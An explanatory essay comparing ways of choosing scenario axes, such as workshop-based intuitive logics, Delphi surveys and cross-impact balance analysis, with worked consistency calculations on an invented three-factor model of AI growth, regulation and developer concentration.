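# Comparing methods for choosing scenario dimensions, and what the comparisons say about AI scenarios

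## What scenario dimensions are and how methods for choosing them can be compared

A scenario describes one possible future and the developments that could lead to it. Military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s. Companies such as General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell followed at the end of the 1960s, and scenarios are now common in energy policy, climate research, land-use planning and corporate strategy. An exercise usually produces several scenarios that differ in a few uncertain factors, often only two.

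Workshop participants most often choose those factors, but surveys of experts, formal scoring of how factors influence one another, and computer simulations can all do part of the work. For artificial intelligence (AI), the factors could also come from the cruxes of expert disagreement, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on some larger question. Testing whether any of these methods leads to better scenarios requires some agreement on what the choice consists of and what "better" means.

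### Scenarios, axes and the two-by-two matrix

An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, even if its authors don't think it likely, whereas a forecast claims what will probably happen. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, warn against reading scenarios as predictions, but note that readers regularly treat one scenario as the future even when its alternatives are presented with it. Having alternatives is part of the concept of a scenario, and when Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, analysed the vocabulary of 77 published definitions, about a fifth of it concerned the idea that scenarios exist in sets whose members differ meaningfully from one another.

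A scenario dimension, or axis, is a factor that the makers of a scenario set use to distinguish its scenarios. It must vary across the set, though other factors may vary too. The choice of dimensions therefore determines what readers will compare and what they may overlook. For example, four AI scenarios that differ in the speed of progress could all have the same country in the lead, and nothing in the set would prompt readers to consider what happens if another country overtakes it.

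The ends of an axis matter as much as its name. A guide from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, gives the example of an axis for the pace of AI adoption that runs from "rapid, equitable adoption" to "slow, uneven adoption". These ends combine speed with fairness, so a future of rapid but unequal adoption doesn't fit anywhere on the axis.

A two-by-two matrix crosses the extremes of two axes to make four scenarios. For example, the axes could be the speed of AI capability growth (slow or fast) and the strictness of regulation (light or strict). If growth is fast and regulation is light, companies release increasingly powerful systems with little supervision. If growth is fast and regulation is strict, the systems improve just as quickly, but companies need a licence for each release. Slow growth under strict regulation might become a story about an industry that regulators deliberately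 held back. Under light regulation, it might become a story about a technology that disappointed its investors and that no parliament tried to restrain. The writers then fill in employment, military use and everything else to suit each scenario.

The example also shows a weakness of the matrix, which presents all four corners as equals. The two axes are not independent, because strict rules may slow growth and fast growth may provoke strict rules, so some corners need more explaining than others.

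The two-by-two matrix is nonetheless the default. In *The current state of scenario development* (2007), Bishop, Hines and Collins sorted 23 techniques into eight categories and regretted that most practitioners did not know the two-by-two was only one of many. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (2014), Ramirez and Wilkinson found that interpretations of the matrix vary significantly even among practitioners of the same school, so two studies that both claim to test it may be testing different things.

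### Four steps at which methods differ

To build a set of scenarios, someone has to list the factors that might matter, rank them, combine their possible outcomes into whole futures, and select a few of those futures to write up.

The list of factors can come from desk research, workshops or rounds of surveys. Kosow and Gaßner see a trade-off between desk research, which gives the list a stronger theoretical basis, and participation, which adds what people know but have never written down and makes them more inclined to treat the result as their own. Ranking the factors usually means asking which have the most impact and are the most uncertain.

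Combining factors quickly produces an unmanageable number of scenarios. Ten factors with four possible outcomes each yield 4¹⁰ combinations, or a little over a million, as Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) point out in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*. A two-by-two matrix avoids this problem because it has only four combinations. Any method that keeps more factors needs one rule for discarding most combinations and another for selecting among the rest, since Kosow and Gaßner estimate that people can work with four or five scenarios at most. The selection rule can favour futures in which a policy fails, or futures that differ as much as possible. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) uses both criteria.

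The main methods focus on different steps. Intuitive logics is the workshop tradition behind the two-by-two matrix. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), experts judge how each factor influences every other factor, and analysts use those judgements to score whole combinations. In scenario discovery, analysts run a simulation model many times and look for the input ranges that best predict that a policy will fail.

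| Method | Listing factors | Ranking them | Combining outcomes | Selecting a small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive logics | **Participants propose them** | **Participants judge impact and uncertainty** | Writers fit other factors to each corner by intuition | The matrix fixes the number at four |
| Delphi survey | **Experts propose or amend them** | **Experts rate them over several rounds** | Usually a task for another method | Usually a task for another method |
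| CIB | Literature, interviews or a workshop supply them | The same sources supply the ranking | **A calculation scores every combination** | Analysts choose among combinations that score well |
| Scenario discovery | The model's builders have already fixed the inputs | **An algorithm finds the inputs that best predict failure** | The model computes the result of each run | **Clusters of failing runs become scenarios** |

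*Bold type marks the steps on which each method mainly acts.*

An older classification by Börjeson and her colleagues, which Bishop and colleagues describe, makes similar distinctions. It separates techniques that generate ideas, such as workshops and surveys, from those that integrate parts into wholes and those that check consistency, such as cross-impact analysis. On this view, workshops and cross-impact calculations serve different purposes more than they compete, and many projects use both.

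This makes comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose a CIB project produces more coherent scenarios than a workshop did on the same topic. The CIB team probably started from a different list of factors, kept more of them, asked different people, and chose its final scenarios by a different rule. Any of these differences could explain the result, not only the choice of axes. To isolate the effect of that choice, an investigator would have to give both groups the same list of factors, the same way of combining outcomes and the same number of scenarios, so that only the ranking differed. Cruxes affect listing and ranking, so testing them requires this kind of comparison. Studies of whole methods seldom come close to this level of control.

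### Consistency, diversity and usefulness

Consistency is the degree to which the parts of a scenario can occur together, given what people believe about how those parts influence each other. Kosow and Gaßner give an example of an inconsistent scenario, in which research on drinking-water technology dwindles while the technology makes great progress.

To measure consistency, Seeve and Vilkkumaa ask experts to rate every pair of outcomes from −3 (strongly inconsistent) to +3 (strongly consistent), then average the ratings of the pairs in each scenario. In their example of a hypothetical Finnish electricity company, one scenario combines traditional competitors, few customers switching supplier and gradual digitalisation. All three pairs of these outcomes are rated +3, so the scenario scores 3. If newcomers from other industries replace the traditional competitors, two of the three ratings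 drop to −3 and the score falls to −1.

Rating outcomes in pairs means that, for ten factors with four outcomes each, experts make 720 judgements instead of about a million. A scenario's score depends on the scale, because simple averaging lets several good pairs make up for one bad pair, while a stricter scale rules out any scenario with a flat contradiction. Scores from studies with different scales are therefore not comparable, and a high score on any scale means only that the scenario agrees with what the raters already believed.

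Diversity is how far the scenarios in a set differ from one another and how much of the range of possible futures they cover. One can count the factors on which each pair of scenarios differs, or check whether every outcome of every factor appears in at least one scenario. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* names two common faults that such measures should catch: sets that cluster around business as usual, and sets that mix mild and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. The results depend heavily on which factors are measured. A two-by-two matrix always covers the extremes of its own two axes, so a fair test has to use a longer list of factors that wasn't chosen to favor either method.

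These two criteria, consistency and range, can conflict, as the electricity example shows. Seeve and Vilkkumaa take the six most consistent combinations of three factors and look for the smallest group that includes every outcome at least once. That group has four scenarios, each scoring 2.33. It leaves out the two most consistent combinations, which score 3 and 2.67, because they add no outcome that the other four lack. Choosing only the most consistent scenarios would lose part of the range. The same conflict can arise in expert judgment, because a future that breaks with present patterns will often look inconsistent to experts whose sense of what goes together comes from the present.

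Usefulness is whether scenarios help the people who use them to understand, decide or prepare better. In *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*, Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023) distinguish this effect on practitioners from quality checks on the scenarios themselves, and find that researchers have studied it far less. A researcher can test participants before and after a workshop, or follow what an organisation goes on to decide. Usefulness is hard to measure in practice because scenarios look decades ahead, and many other things will have influenced the outcome by the time a decision has played out. Consultants also do much of the work under confidentiality, and staff who took part move on and take what they learned with them. Even clear evidence that scenarios influenced a decision would not show that they improved it.

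Usefulness also conflicts with the other two. Gall and colleagues note that two scenarios encourage either-or thinking and twenty are more than a designer can handle, yet wider coverage tends to need more scenarios. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) measured six major global sets and found relatively good diversity, but also a trade-off between covering more of the possible futures and avoiding scenarios that largely repeat others. A calculation that raises consistency can also reduce trust if participants cannot follow it, and Seeve and Vilkkumaa built a visual tool to address this risk.

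### What kinds of evidence exist, and how far to trust them

Randomised experiments provide the strongest evidence on whether one method causes better results than another. The investigator assigns people or groups to methods at random, so differences in talent or enthusiasm should even out. But an exercise short and uniform enough to randomise is less realistic than a year-long project inside a ministry, and it cannot follow decisions for a decade. Real projects are hard to standardise. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, quotes the scenario researcher Chermack on how customised projects, varied methods and differing time spans hinder research. An experiment also isolates the effect of the choice of axes only if everything else stays the same.

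Re-analysis of published scenarios comes next, and it may be the best evidence available on consistency and diversity. An outsider applies one measure to all the finished scenario sets, as Carlsen and colleagues did, and others can repeat the analysis to check the result. It also uses scenarios produced in practice rather than in classroom exercises. However, it cannot separate the effect of the method from those of the team, the topic or the budget, and it does not show whether the scenarios helped anybody.

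Retrospective checks compare old scenarios with what happened later. IAMC, a consortium of research groups that model the economy, energy and climate together, uses a narrow version in its 2026 vetting rules, which exclude scenarios whose figures differ from recorded emissions by more than 20% for 2010, 2015 or 2020, or by more than 30% for 2025. This can identify scenarios with the wrong starting point, but it does little to test whether the axes were well chosen. A better test is whether the axes included the factors that turned out to matter. However, each set of scenarios can be compared with only one outcome, and a judge who knows that outcome will find it hard not to see signs of it in the set.

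Interviews and surveys of users can reveal things the other sources miss, such as whether anyone opened the report again after the launch, but they are weak evidence of whether the scenarios helped. PBL (2019), the Dutch environmental assessment agency, cites a survey of staff at government departments and related research institutes in which nearly all respondents knew of scenarios and more than 90% used them. This shows that scenarios were used, but not that they were beneficial. People who have spent days on an exercise also have reasons to speak well of it, and most have experienced only one method, so they cannot compare methods.

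Authors' reports on their own projects are the most common evidence and the weakest. They can show that a method is workable and how much time and expertise it takes, but they rarely include a rival method, and failures are less likely to be published. A direct comparison by a method's inventors is stronger evidence, but it needs careful interpretation. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) compares its own technique with scenario matrices, generic archetypes and clustering, and reports that it can produce more diverse, plausible and comprehensive sets of scenarios. However, the technique was designed to optimise those same qualities, and the only test was in a deliberately simple simulation of residential segregation. The result is good evidence that the optimisation works, but much weaker evidence that a planner with a messier problem should give up the matrix.

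## The case for letting workshop participants choose

Intuitive logics goes back to Herman Kahn's scenario work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Shell took the approach over from Kahn. *Prospective thinking scenario planning meets neuroscience* (McKiernan, 2016) describes it as a mainly qualitative challenge to highly quantitative forecasting.

In 1968 Pierre Wack, then director of economics at Shell's French company, drew a two-by-two matrix for a long-term planning project. Its axes were the availability of natural gas and whether France would liberalise its oil regime. *Using Scenarios* (Chermack, 2022) reports that the matrix did not come from a sticky-note exercise and that no surviving notes explain why Wack picked these two variables. Chermack can only suppose that both looked highly uncertain to someone who knew the context as Wack did.

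The gap in the record matters because people still cite Shell's anticipation of the 1970s oil crises as proof that scenario planning works. That success is poor evidence for letting a group choose the axes, since the first matrix may well have been the work of one well-informed economist. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2023) reports that the standard workshop came later, in the 1980s, when Global Business Network, a company founded by former Shell employees, developed it for managers with little time and shrinking strategy budgets.

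### From the agenda to factors A and B

In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide the procedure into eight stages, the first five of which determine the axes. Derbyshire and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented mining company that supplies rare-earth metals for electric-car batteries.

In stage 1 the team agrees on a focal issue and a timescale, here the company's valuation in five years. This choice is already a judgement about axes, because a factor counts only if it affects the focal issue. If the company had asked about its safety record instead, it would have got different scenarios.

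In stage 2, participants write down factors, which the tradition calls driving forces, first alone and then as a group. Many teams work through political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal headings to avoid missing a whole field. The mining team might list electricity prices, charging networks and alternative forms of transport. The lists get long, and one note in an example from Wright and colleagues is numbered 124.

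In Stage 3, the group reduces the number of forces to consider by sorting related ones into clusters, drawing arrows for cause and effect, and naming each cluster. In an example about housing, interest rates, land zoning, available funding and developers' interest all go into a cluster called "level of growth in inner city housing". Another group could have sorted the same forces under access to credit. The name matters because it may become an axis. The group keeps only the clusters it considers broadest and most critical.

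In stage 4, the team gives each remaining cluster two extreme but plausible outcomes. For the mining company, these include outcomes such as electric-car sales of 20 million or 100 million a year, and a Bank of England interest rate of −2% or 15%. The team sets these limits by judging what it finds believable, without using a formula.

In stage 5, the impact and uncertainty matrix, participants plot each cluster by its impact on the focal issue and its predictability. They then pick the two clusters that combine high impact with low predictability, and these become factors A and B.

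Derbyshire and colleagues point out that the literature hardly explains what "uncertainty" means at this stage. A participant could be unsure how strongly car sales will affect the company's value, whether 20 and 100 million are the right limits, or which of the two limits sales will be closer to. Participants who understand the question differently will rank the same factors differently and may think they disagree about the car market. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that only the third kind of uncertainty should count.

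A facilitator's sense of a good story may override even a clear ranking by participants. The consultancy Serious Insights describes an exercise for the University System of Georgia in which the source of education funding won the most votes. But the consultant judged it a poor axis for a project on the future of learning because it offered too little divergence and too little material for stories.

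In the remaining stages, the team crosses the extremes of A and B, adds descriptors to each of the four corners, and splits into sub-groups that write the scenario storylines.

### Why defenders want users to choose

The case for letting participants choose the axes starts from the purpose of scenarios. Futurescreening (2015), summarising work by Chermack and Coons on Wack's ideas, says the main purpose is to change how decision-makers see the world, so that they act from a wider point of view. On that account, good axes unsettle the assumptions of particular people facing a particular decision. Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) argue in *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly* that scenarios should have a named user and a specific use from the start, and that those written for "anyone" are relevant to no one without a lot of rework. The mining company's managers know which investments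 they are about to make and what they have been taking for granted, while an outside analyst with a better model of the car market may know neither.

Defenders also expect people to accept and remember what they helped to build. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, review work arguing that participation increases commitment. They also cite Bowman's view that people change their mindset only by taking part in the storytelling. If Bowman is right, an expert could choose better axes than managers would and still achieve less, because the managers would have missed the arguments that led to them.

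The same review contains a warning about this claim. In one project, senior people from several organisations agreed on a list of actions and accepted personal responsibility for them, but months later there was little or no sign that they had followed up. Participants can also forget the details of the scenarios if weeks pass between building and using them.

The case for simplicity is easier to accept, because someone who missed the workshop can understand the logic of four scenarios from two questions. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed, flexibility and diversity of the group as characteristic features of the technique, and the British government's worksheet for facilitators, *Scenarios* (2024), uses a two-by-two matrix.

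But experts in this tradition do not defend quick workshops. Futurescreening's summary warns managers against consultants who sell a group experience, and says that two days in a workshop cannot replace deep thinking. Ramirez and colleagues mock the idea of producing scenarios in an afternoon, and want outsiders whose views conflict. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, observed groups of MBA students using the method for a theoretical client and concluded that they need an experienced facilitator throughout, and that rushed groups tend to recombine familiar factors. Wright and Cairns (2020), in *Does the facilitator of a scenario development activity need substantive knowledge of the focal topic?*, say the facilitator need not be an expert on the topic, and put more weight on active involvement with the participants. The best case for workshops therefore supports a slow and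 fairly expensive process, which gives up some of the speed that made the matrix popular.

It is less clear whether even the slow version works. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013), in *Does the intuitive logics method – and its recent enhancements – produce "effective" scenarios?*, identify three objectives of scenario methods in the literature: understanding causes, challenging conventional thinking and improving decisions. They find a strong case that intuitive logics is designed to address the first two, but find that it does not directly address decisions unless a team adds a separate technique for scoring strategies. They conclude that "scenario planning" is a misnomer.

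A method designed for an objective may also fail to achieve it, and *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* finds many success stories but few rigorous evaluations.

### Grids and frames

Some of the disagreement over the two-by-two matrix comes from different ideas of what it is. Ramirez and Wilkinson distinguish a grid from a set of frames, and Chermack illustrates the difference with axis labels. The ends of the axes are absolutes on a grid, such as yes and no, but matters of degree in frames, such as more and less.

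Chermack warns that using absolutes as the ends of an axis easily leads to a good scenario, a bad one and a continuation of the present. He advises making the ends qualitatively different and describing each in three or four short phrases. An axis for AI regulation might then run from government licences before release to lawsuits after harm, instead of from strict to light. This gives writers more to work with, but a country could have both licences and lawsuits, or neither, and the axis can't represent either case. UNDP's axis for AI adoption has the same problem.

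Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, want the opposite. They accept an axis only if its two sides exclude each other and together cover every case. This rule suits a matrix meant to map the possible futures. It matters less if the matrix only has to give managers four unfamiliar ways of looking at their business, though there is then less reason to think the matrix covers the range of possible futures.

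### What the matrix leaves out

Roth and colleagues also argue that two axes leave out most of the possible scenarios. Their example is a published matrix on digital transformation. One axis runs from laissez-faire to proactive public policy, and the other from business process management to collaboration management. Treating each of the four ends as a separate feature that may be present or absent gives 2⁴, or 16, combinations, of which the matrix shows four. One of the missing twelve has an entrepreneurial state competing with other entrepreneurs in a laissez-faire economy.

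The count exaggerates the loss, since a combination may not be a plausible or interesting future. Roth and colleagues think it understandable to leave out the combination with none of the four features, and they accept that a two-by-two is enough in many cases if its distinctions are sound. But the example shows that supposed opposites can coexist.

Defenders can reply that the workshop doesn't discard the other factors, because each axis stands for a whole cluster and the rest return as descriptors in stage 7. This fairly answers the charge that they disappear, but a descriptor takes whichever outcome seems to suit its corner, so readers may never see it in another setting.

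Any method that ends with four scenarios has a version of this problem, but writers can still choose the four well. With three factors that have two outcomes each, the right four scenarios can pair each outcome with every outcome of the other two factors, but the standard procedure doesn't lead writers to them.

### Factors that move together

Ranking factors one at a time also doesn't stop a team from picking two that depend on each other, as AI growth and regulation do. The mining company's axes depend on each other too, since an interest rate of 15% would make car loans expensive and hold down sales.

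In this tradition, clustering should already have put closely related forces together. A 2011 handbook by Wright and Cairns, which Roth and colleagues quote, adds a further safeguard. If the team finds any of the four combinations implausible, it should merge A and B into one factor and bring in the next candidate, factor C.

This check catches contradictions, but two factors can influence each other strongly without making any corner implausible. It also relies on the people who picked the pair to notice the problem. UNDP asks users to consider interdependence earlier, while choosing drivers, but notes that drivers with many links are often high-impact. A team that favours well-connected drivers for this reason is more likely to choose two that are connected to each other.

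### Who steers the choice

In their 2019 review, Wright and colleagues find nothing in the basic method to offset differences in status. Junior participants may keep quiet about a factor that their managers would rather not discuss, and the final ranking will still look like a consensus. Participants write down forces individually in stage 2, which offers some protection, but they do the clustering and ranking in front of each other.

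Excluding senior people would be a poor solution, because the case for participation depends on having the decision-makers in the room, and Chermack finds that scenario building gets much more traction when leaders take part. The review prefers to collect views through an anonymous Delphi survey. Of the combinations it considers, only intuitive logics with Delphi ensures that power and status do not influence the process. This remedy is a considerable concession because it takes part of the choice out of the workshop.

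### Repairs to the method

Many of the proposed improvements do not change the axes. In one, people from outside the team play stakeholders and react to events in a storyline. In another, the four sub-groups criticise each other's scenarios and then revise their own. The 2019 review cites an experiment on group decisions in which participants rated this kind of organised conflict above ordinary consensus-seeking, though their ratings do not show that the decisions were better. Both techniques may improve the stories, but the team uses them only after choosing A and B.

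Other fixes apply earlier in the process. In *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis of causation*, Derbyshire and Wright (2017) argue that teams focus too much on events that trigger other events. They add other kinds of cause, drawn from Aristotle, including the structures that permit or block an action and the motives of those with power to act. The mining team would then have to consider export laws and the aims of the governments behind them, as well as the next change in price.

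In the "backwards logic" method, a team starts from its organisation's objectives, imagines extreme success and failure, and works back to what could cause each. The team then asks whether an even more extreme result is plausible and, if not, writes down why. Wright and colleagues recommend this method because reasoning forward from familiar causes tends to produce plausible but unsurprising scenarios.

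Derbyshire and colleagues propose fixing the ranking itself by choosing as axes the two critical factors with the lowest evidential weight, Keynes's term for how complete the evidence is. They borrow the example of Miss Julie, who bets on tennis. She knows everything about the players in one match and expects it to be close, and she knows nothing about the players in another. She gives each player a 50% chance in both matches, but her evidence is far less complete in the second. Ranking factors by evidential weight would at least mean that participants were all answering the same question. They would still have to estimate how much they don't know, and Derbyshire and colleagues admit that comparisons can be ambiguous, as when one factor has more settled evidence than another but also more room for surprises.

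Roth and colleagues would drop the limit of two factors. They turn each factor into a yes-or-no distinction and list every combination in a table, including a "null scenario" in which none of the chosen factors matters. Three factors give eight rows, which a group can discuss in full, but with a longer list the group again needs a rule for choosing among combinations.

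## The case for cross-impact balance analysis

Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) is a rule for choosing among the possible combinations of outcomes for a longer list of factors. Experts judge how the factors influence one another, and the method keeps the combinations in which those influences don't push any factor away from its assumed outcome. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, traces the method to his own work in 2001 for a German study of electricity market liberalisation. Researchers have since applied it to topics including water supply and the Iran nuclear deal, and used it to re-check published climate scenarios.

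Gordon and Hayward introduced the first cross-impact method in 1968, before CIB existed. Many early versions relied on probabilities, such as how likely strict regulation would be if growth were fast. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that experts who estimate many such probabilities can contradict themselves, so that no set of probabilities fits all their estimates. In CIB, experts give only the direction and strength of each influence.

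### From judgements to scores

*An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) summarises the method in four steps. The team chooses the factors, lists a few possible outcomes for each, judges how the outcomes influence each other, and checks every combination of outcomes for consistency. The judgements usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence. Each judgement covers only direct influence in one direction, so the team judges the effect of growth on regulation separately from the effect of regulation on growth.

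In this invented example, a panel describes the future of AI with three factors: capability growth (fast or slow), regulation (strict or loose) and the number of leading developers (few or many). Its members think that fast growth slightly discourages strict regulation, because governments fear losing the lead, and favours a small number of developers, because few companies can afford to keep up. They also think that strict regulation slows growth and slightly favours large companies with legal departments. A few large developers can pool money and staff, which speeds up growth a little, and they lobby against strict rules.

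| Influence of | on fast | on slow | on strict | on loose | on few | on many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | | | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Slow growth | | | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Strict regulation | −2 | +2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Loose regulation | +2 | −2 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Few developers | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Many developers | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | | |

Opposite outcomes always have opposite signs here. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) recommends that the influences of one outcome on another factor add up to zero, since whatever promotes one outcome hinders its alternatives. It does not require opposite signs.

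To test a combination, the analyst adds up the influences on each outcome. One example is the combination of "fast growth", "strict regulation" and "few developers". "Strict regulation" contributes −2 to "fast growth" and "few developers" contributes +1, so "fast growth" scores −1 and "slow growth" scores +1. "Fast growth" and "few developers" each contribute −1 to "strict regulation", which scores −2, while "loose regulation" scores +2. "Few developers" scores +3 because both other factors raise its score, and "many developers" scores −3. A factor's impact balance is the set of scores for its outcomes.

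The consistency rule is that no other outcome of a factor may score higher than the one the scenario assumes. Ties pass. In symbols, let C(a → b) be the judged influence of outcome a on outcome b. The score of b is then

θ(b) = Σ C(a → b),

where the sum runs over the outcomes a that the scenario assumes for all the other factors. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, θ(assumed outcome) ≥ θ(any alternative).

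The example breaks this rule twice. Growth falls short by 2, the distance from −1 to +1, and regulation falls short by 4. A scenario's inconsistency score is its largest shortfall, so this one scores 4. The same calculation for all eight combinations gives the following results.

| Combination | Shortfall in growth | Shortfall in regulation | Shortfall in developers | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
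| **Fast, loose, few** | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| **Slow, strict, many** | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Fast, loose, many | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow, strict, few | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast, strict, few | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Slow, loose, many | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fast, strict, many | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow, loose, few | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

*Bold type marks the two consistent scenarios.*

A two-by-two matrix of growth against regulation therefore has two empty cells, because fast growth is inconsistent with strict regulation and slow growth with loose regulation, whatever the number of developers. Replacing regulation with the number of developers would also leave two cells empty, because fast growth is consistent only with few developers and slow growth only with many. On this panel's judgements, the three factors amount to a single axis, so a second one has to come from outside the list. The workshop safeguard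 of merging two dependent factors and bringing in the next candidate would fail here if that candidate were the number of developers.

With three factors, a careful group might notice this without a calculation. It gets harder when influences pass through several factors. Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who affect one another's opinions, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion. Neither influences the other directly, but they both pay attention to Helen.

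### Why advocates trust the calculation

The main argument for CIB is that people cannot weigh all the influences between factors in their heads. Weimer-Jehle points out that ten factors can influence each other in 90 ways, and about half of these matter in a typical study, so someone composing a scenario by intuition would have to weigh about 45 relationships. With just three possible outcomes each, the ten factors have about 59,000 combinations. He cites the psychologist George Miller, who concluded in 1956 that people can reliably process only about seven interacting elements at once.

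Miller's limit matters less in a workshop than for one person working alone, because several people share the work and write their ideas down. The number of combinations is a stronger argument against workshops. No group can discuss 59,000 futures, so a group relying on intuition examines a few and never learns what the others contain.

Weimer-Jehle also borrows a comparison from Vanessa Schweizer, who has used CIB in climate work. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts predict better by discussing a case or by applying a fixed formula to its data, for example when they judge whether an offender will reoffend. The evidence in psychology favours formulas, and CIB is also a fixed procedure for combining information. But psychologists could compare their predictions with what happened. Nobody can yet do that for a scenario set in 2040, and CIB's inputs are themselves expert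 judgements. The comparison is therefore a good reason to let software combine the judgements, but it doesn't show that the judgements are right.

Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) make the most ambitious claim for the method in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*. They distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that CIB is more objective than the traditional ways of developing socioeconomic scenarios, which they consider very subjective. They discuss the criticism that some of the seven meanings are inappropriate for scenario work, but conclude that climate research needs all of them because it studies a system that exists independently of anyone's opinion.

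How far the claim that CIB is objective holds depends on what "objective" means. If it means that two analysts with the same matrix will get the same scenarios, CIB clearly does better than a workshop. CIB also does well if "objective" means open to public criticism, because the matrix records every judgement. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, treats this traceability as a criterion of scenario quality and notes that it is hard to achieve in practice. The claim is weakest if "objective" means independent of what particular people believe. A second panel could fill in the same matrix differently, and Weimer-Jehle concedes in a book heading that CIB studies "mental models of reality", not reality itself. The argument from climate science also matters less to a company whose managers want to challenge their own assumptions.

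Because the judgements in the AI example are public, a critic can change them and see whether the same scenarios still pass. Suppose a critic thinks that fast growth provokes strict regulation, and changes that judgement from −1 to +1, with the matching change for slow growth. The same two scenarios pass. If the critic also thinks that strict regulation slows growth only a little, and changes that judgement from −2 to −1, with the matching change for loose regulation, four scenarios pass. There is one in each cell of the matrix of growth against regulation, though some of their outcomes pass only as ties.

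The critic has found exactly which two beliefs together keep the cells empty, which would be very difficult to work out from workshop notes. But the test also shows that changing judgements by no more than two points can turn the axes from redundant to usable. A CIB study that reports only its consistent scenarios, without trying other plausible judgements, can therefore make a result look more robust than it is.

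A panel's disagreements need the same treatment. If half the members think that fast growth leads to strict regulation and half think the opposite, their judgements can average to zero, which is nobody's view. Weimer-Jehle's book describes summing the experts' matrices, sending disputed judgements through a Delphi survey, and evaluating each matrix separately to compare the resulting scenarios. Separate evaluation takes more work, but it can show which disagreements change the scenarios.

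### Morphological analysis as a lighter alternative

Morphological analysis also starts from a list of factors and their outcomes. The team then crosses out each pair of outcomes that cannot occur together and keeps every combination with no crossed-out pair. The team doesn't judge which outcomes cause others, or how strongly.

For the three AI factors, a team would consider 12 pairs of outcomes. It would probably find none of them impossible, since a country can have strict regulation and fast growth at the same time, and would therefore keep all eight combinations. CIB rejects six of the eight combinations because it requires the rest of the scenario, taken together, to favor each outcome at least as strongly as its alternatives.

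CIB can also keep a combination that a strict pairwise test would remove. In the consistent scenario with fast growth, loose regulation and few developers, loose regulation works against having few developers (−1), but fast growth outweighs it (+2). A team that crossed out the pair "loose regulation, few developers" would lose one of only two scenarios that pass in CIB. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's averaged ratings are also less strict than crossing out pairs, but they do not represent the direction of influence.

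Morphological analysis has advantages when little is known. People may be confident that two outcomes contradict each other without knowing whether to score an influence +1 or +3. It also needs only half as many judgements as cross-impact balance analysis, because each pair is considered once rather than in both directions. However, it leaves many more combinations of outcomes, so the choice of a few scenarios to write up depends more on some other rule.

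Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) observe in *Polyscene* that both methods return an end state without the sequence of events that leads to it. Their own program searches for chains of events. Ross and Ross (2026) acknowledge in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* that even a CIB scenario may not hold together as a narrative, although the matrix gives writers a set of causes to work with.

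### The factors still come from people

CIB cannot reveal that a team has left out an important factor, because the calculation begins after the team has chosen the factors, defined their outcomes and decided how broad each should be. A broad factor such as capability growth can also hide separate questions, such as whether progress depends on more computing power or on AI systems doing research. If the list of factors came from a hurried workshop, the consistent scenarios will have the same gaps as a matrix from such a workshop.

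Advocates can fairly reply that the list need not come from a workshop, and that CIB can help a team revise it. If a factor influences none of the others, the team can remove it without affecting the rest of the analysis and work out its outcome afterwards. If two candidate axes move together, as growth and regulation did, the team learns this before writing any stories.

The axes can even be added last, to help readers compare scenarios that the analyst has already checked. Weimer-Jehle's book shows how to rate outcomes on two criteria, such as economic and social development, and place the finished scenarios on a map. In another example, about transport in an invented city, he starts from intuitive scenarios on two axes, uses CIB to criticise one of them, then corrects and extends the diagram. This is probably the most natural way to combine CIB with a workshop, but people still have to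 decide which two criteria to use for the map.

### The cost of filling in the matrix

For n factors with s outcomes each, a complete matrix contains n(n − 1)s² judgements. The AI example has 24. Ten factors with four outcomes each need 1,440, twice the number of undirected ratings in Seeve and Vilkkumaa's method. Fifteen factors with three outcomes each need 1,890, which would take a panel more than 31 hours at one minute per judgement. Ross and Ross note that these demands limit how many factors smaller projects can include.

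In practice the burden is lighter. A panel can skip a whole block of judgements if it agrees that one factor has no direct influence on another, and specialists can divide up the remaining blocks. Zhao describes variants of CIB that split the factors into overlapping groups, check each group separately for consistent partial scenarios, and join those that agree on the shared factors. This works when factors that never appear in the same group have no direct influence on each other. Ross and Ross use a language model to simulate the expert panel.

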